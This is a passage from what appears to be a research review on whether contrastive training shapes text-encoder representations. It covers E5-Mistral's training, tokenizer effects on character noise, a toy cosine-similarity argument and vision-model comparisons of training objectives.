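Tao and colleagues say that none of the last four models in the table received the contrastive objective, but one of them, E5-Mistral, did. Its developers fine-tuned it from Mistral 7B, as *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024) describes, and *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025) states that they used a standard contrastive loss. Tao and colleagues also describe its training as contrastive in their own list of models.

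The correction weakens their conclusion because it changes E5-Mistral from a control that behaves as expected to a contrastive encoder that does not follow the common curve. E5-Mistral differs from the nine public encoders in many ways, including its size, left-to-right attention and use of the last token's vector to represent the whole text. Encoders of this kind also often expect an instruction before the text, so how they are tested could matter. With changed characters, E5-Mistral's decay rate was 10.0, closer to the 5.7 to 8.7 of the nine public encoders than to the 12.9 to 28.8 of BERT and RoBERTa, so it may be a partial exception.

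### Why changed characters separate the encoders

A misspelling can break a word into unfamiliar tokens, but removing a word leaves the other tokens intact. Tao and colleagues counted the tokens they had to insert, delete or replace to turn the clean sequence into the damaged one. At a noise rate of 10%, a changed character required 2.7 to 3.7 such edits on average, and a missing word only 1.0 to 1.7. Different tokenizers break the same misspelling in different ways, so the encoders no longer receive comparable input.

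The variation was 8.6% among public encoders with BERT's tokenizer, compared with 14.2% among all nine. The encoders that share this tokenizer are also more alike in other ways, so the tokenizer may not explain the whole difference. CANINE provides a more direct test because it reads single characters instead of subword tokens. After similar contrastive training, it kept 70% of its score when 10% of characters were changed, while three subword encoders kept 49 to 55%. All four did about equally well when words were missing.

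### Similar curves without similar features

Two encoders can respond to noise in the same way without sharing any features. Imagine an encoder that represents a text by adding up one vector per word, with all the vectors equally long and at right angles to one another. If it loses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $n$ different words, the cosine similarity between the original and damaged texts is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)n}{\sqrt n\,\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)n}}=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}.$$

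This is 0.89 when 20% of the words are missing, whatever the directions of the word vectors. Such an encoder would have the same curve whether it gave related words neighbouring coordinates or assigned the coordinates at random. The curve that real encoders share might similarly show only that they spread information fairly evenly over the words of a sentence.

Tao and colleagues found a similar gap between outputs and representations in 18 next-token models. They compared each model's next-token probabilities for clean and damaged text, and the variation with missing words was only 2.0%, or 5.7% on another scaling of the same measurements. But the geometry of the models' middle layers differed widely. These models had no contrastive training, so a common response to missing words does not require it.

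### Features inherited from pretraining

Most contrastive text encoders start from a model that was already trained to predict tokens. The Multilingual E5 encoders, for example, started from MiniLM and XLM-RoBERTa, and all eight of Tao and colleagues' encoders were pretrained. Such an encoder may share features with token-predicting models because it inherited them, as may Dream, which started from Qwen2.5.

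Huh and colleagues compared how SimCSE and RoBERTa arrange 20 colour words. Both arrangements looked similar to human colour perception, and to an arrangement calculated from how often colours occur near each other in photographs. But the version of SimCSE they used was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, so the similarity between the two text models is weak evidence that contrastive and masked training lead to the same geometry. The agreement with photographs is more informative, although they judged it by eye.

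González-Márquez and colleagues found that contrastive training changed the last layers most, and that training only those layers worked about as well as training the whole network. Training on as few as 10,000 short texts produced large improvements. Such brief training probably leaves many of the earlier layers' features in place.

They also trained BERT-base contrastively from random weights. This model came within 2.6 points of the version that started from pretrained weights on texts from the training domain, but was 18.9 points worse on a broad set of tasks. Contrastive training can teach an encoder a good deal about one kind of text without any token prediction. The larger gap could be due to the amount of data rather than a limit of the contrastive loss, because the pretrained version had also learned from far more text.

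A search found no study that used SAEs or probes to compare a text encoder's features before and after contrastive training. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) trained an SAE on the output of a finished encoder, so it cannot show which features contrastive training added. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer by comparing whole representations. It paired language models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then gave both models in each pair the same contrastive training.

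The paired encoders scored within 0.7 points of each other on all three benchmarks. Their overall geometry was also closely aligned, but their nearest neighbours still differed. A further pair consisted of Qwen3-0.6B's base version and a version trained on example answers. After the same contrastive training, the base version scored 53.5 on a multilingual benchmark and the other scored 41.5, so this training does not always erase the effects of earlier training. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) found that the contrastive stage mattered more for embedding scores than the training before it. In both studies, the models in each comparison had the same pretraining, which could account for much of their similarity.

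A better test would train contrastive, masked and next-token models from random weights on the same text, with several seeds of each. The circle of months would be a suitable feature to look for because, by the PMI argument, a contrastive model should learn it if matched texts tend to refer to the same time of year.

### Training objectives in vision models

Objectives are easier to compare in vision, where researchers have trained many models with different losses. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They calculated CKA between every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated these scores between datasets to see whether models that were relatively similar on everyday photographs, for example, were also relatively similar on medical images.

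The average correlation was 0.756. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest between models trained to classify images and models trained to match images with captions. Convolutional networks and Transformers were about equally consistent. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the training objective strongly influences consistency, while architecture matters little.

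The image–caption models had the most similar representations, but the self-supervised models had the most consistent pattern of similarities. The link between similarity and performance that Huh and colleagues emphasise also depended on the images. Models that did well on flowers or other narrow categories tended to have similar representations, but many models that did well on ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, had quite different ones.

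The objective was also correlated with the training data. Only image–caption models were trained on the largest collections, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was a classifier. Some of the apparent effect of the objective could therefore come from the data.

These results are weak evidence about contrastive training of text encoders. Contrastive losses are common among both the self-supervised and the image–caption models, so comparing these groups does not separate the effect of contrastive training from that of prediction. Of the 64 models, 30 were trained on classification with human labels, which has no close equivalent in language model pretraining. The method can still be used for text encoders, because two encoders could look alike on news articles and quite different on computer code. Comparing training objectives on only one collection of texts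 could miss this.
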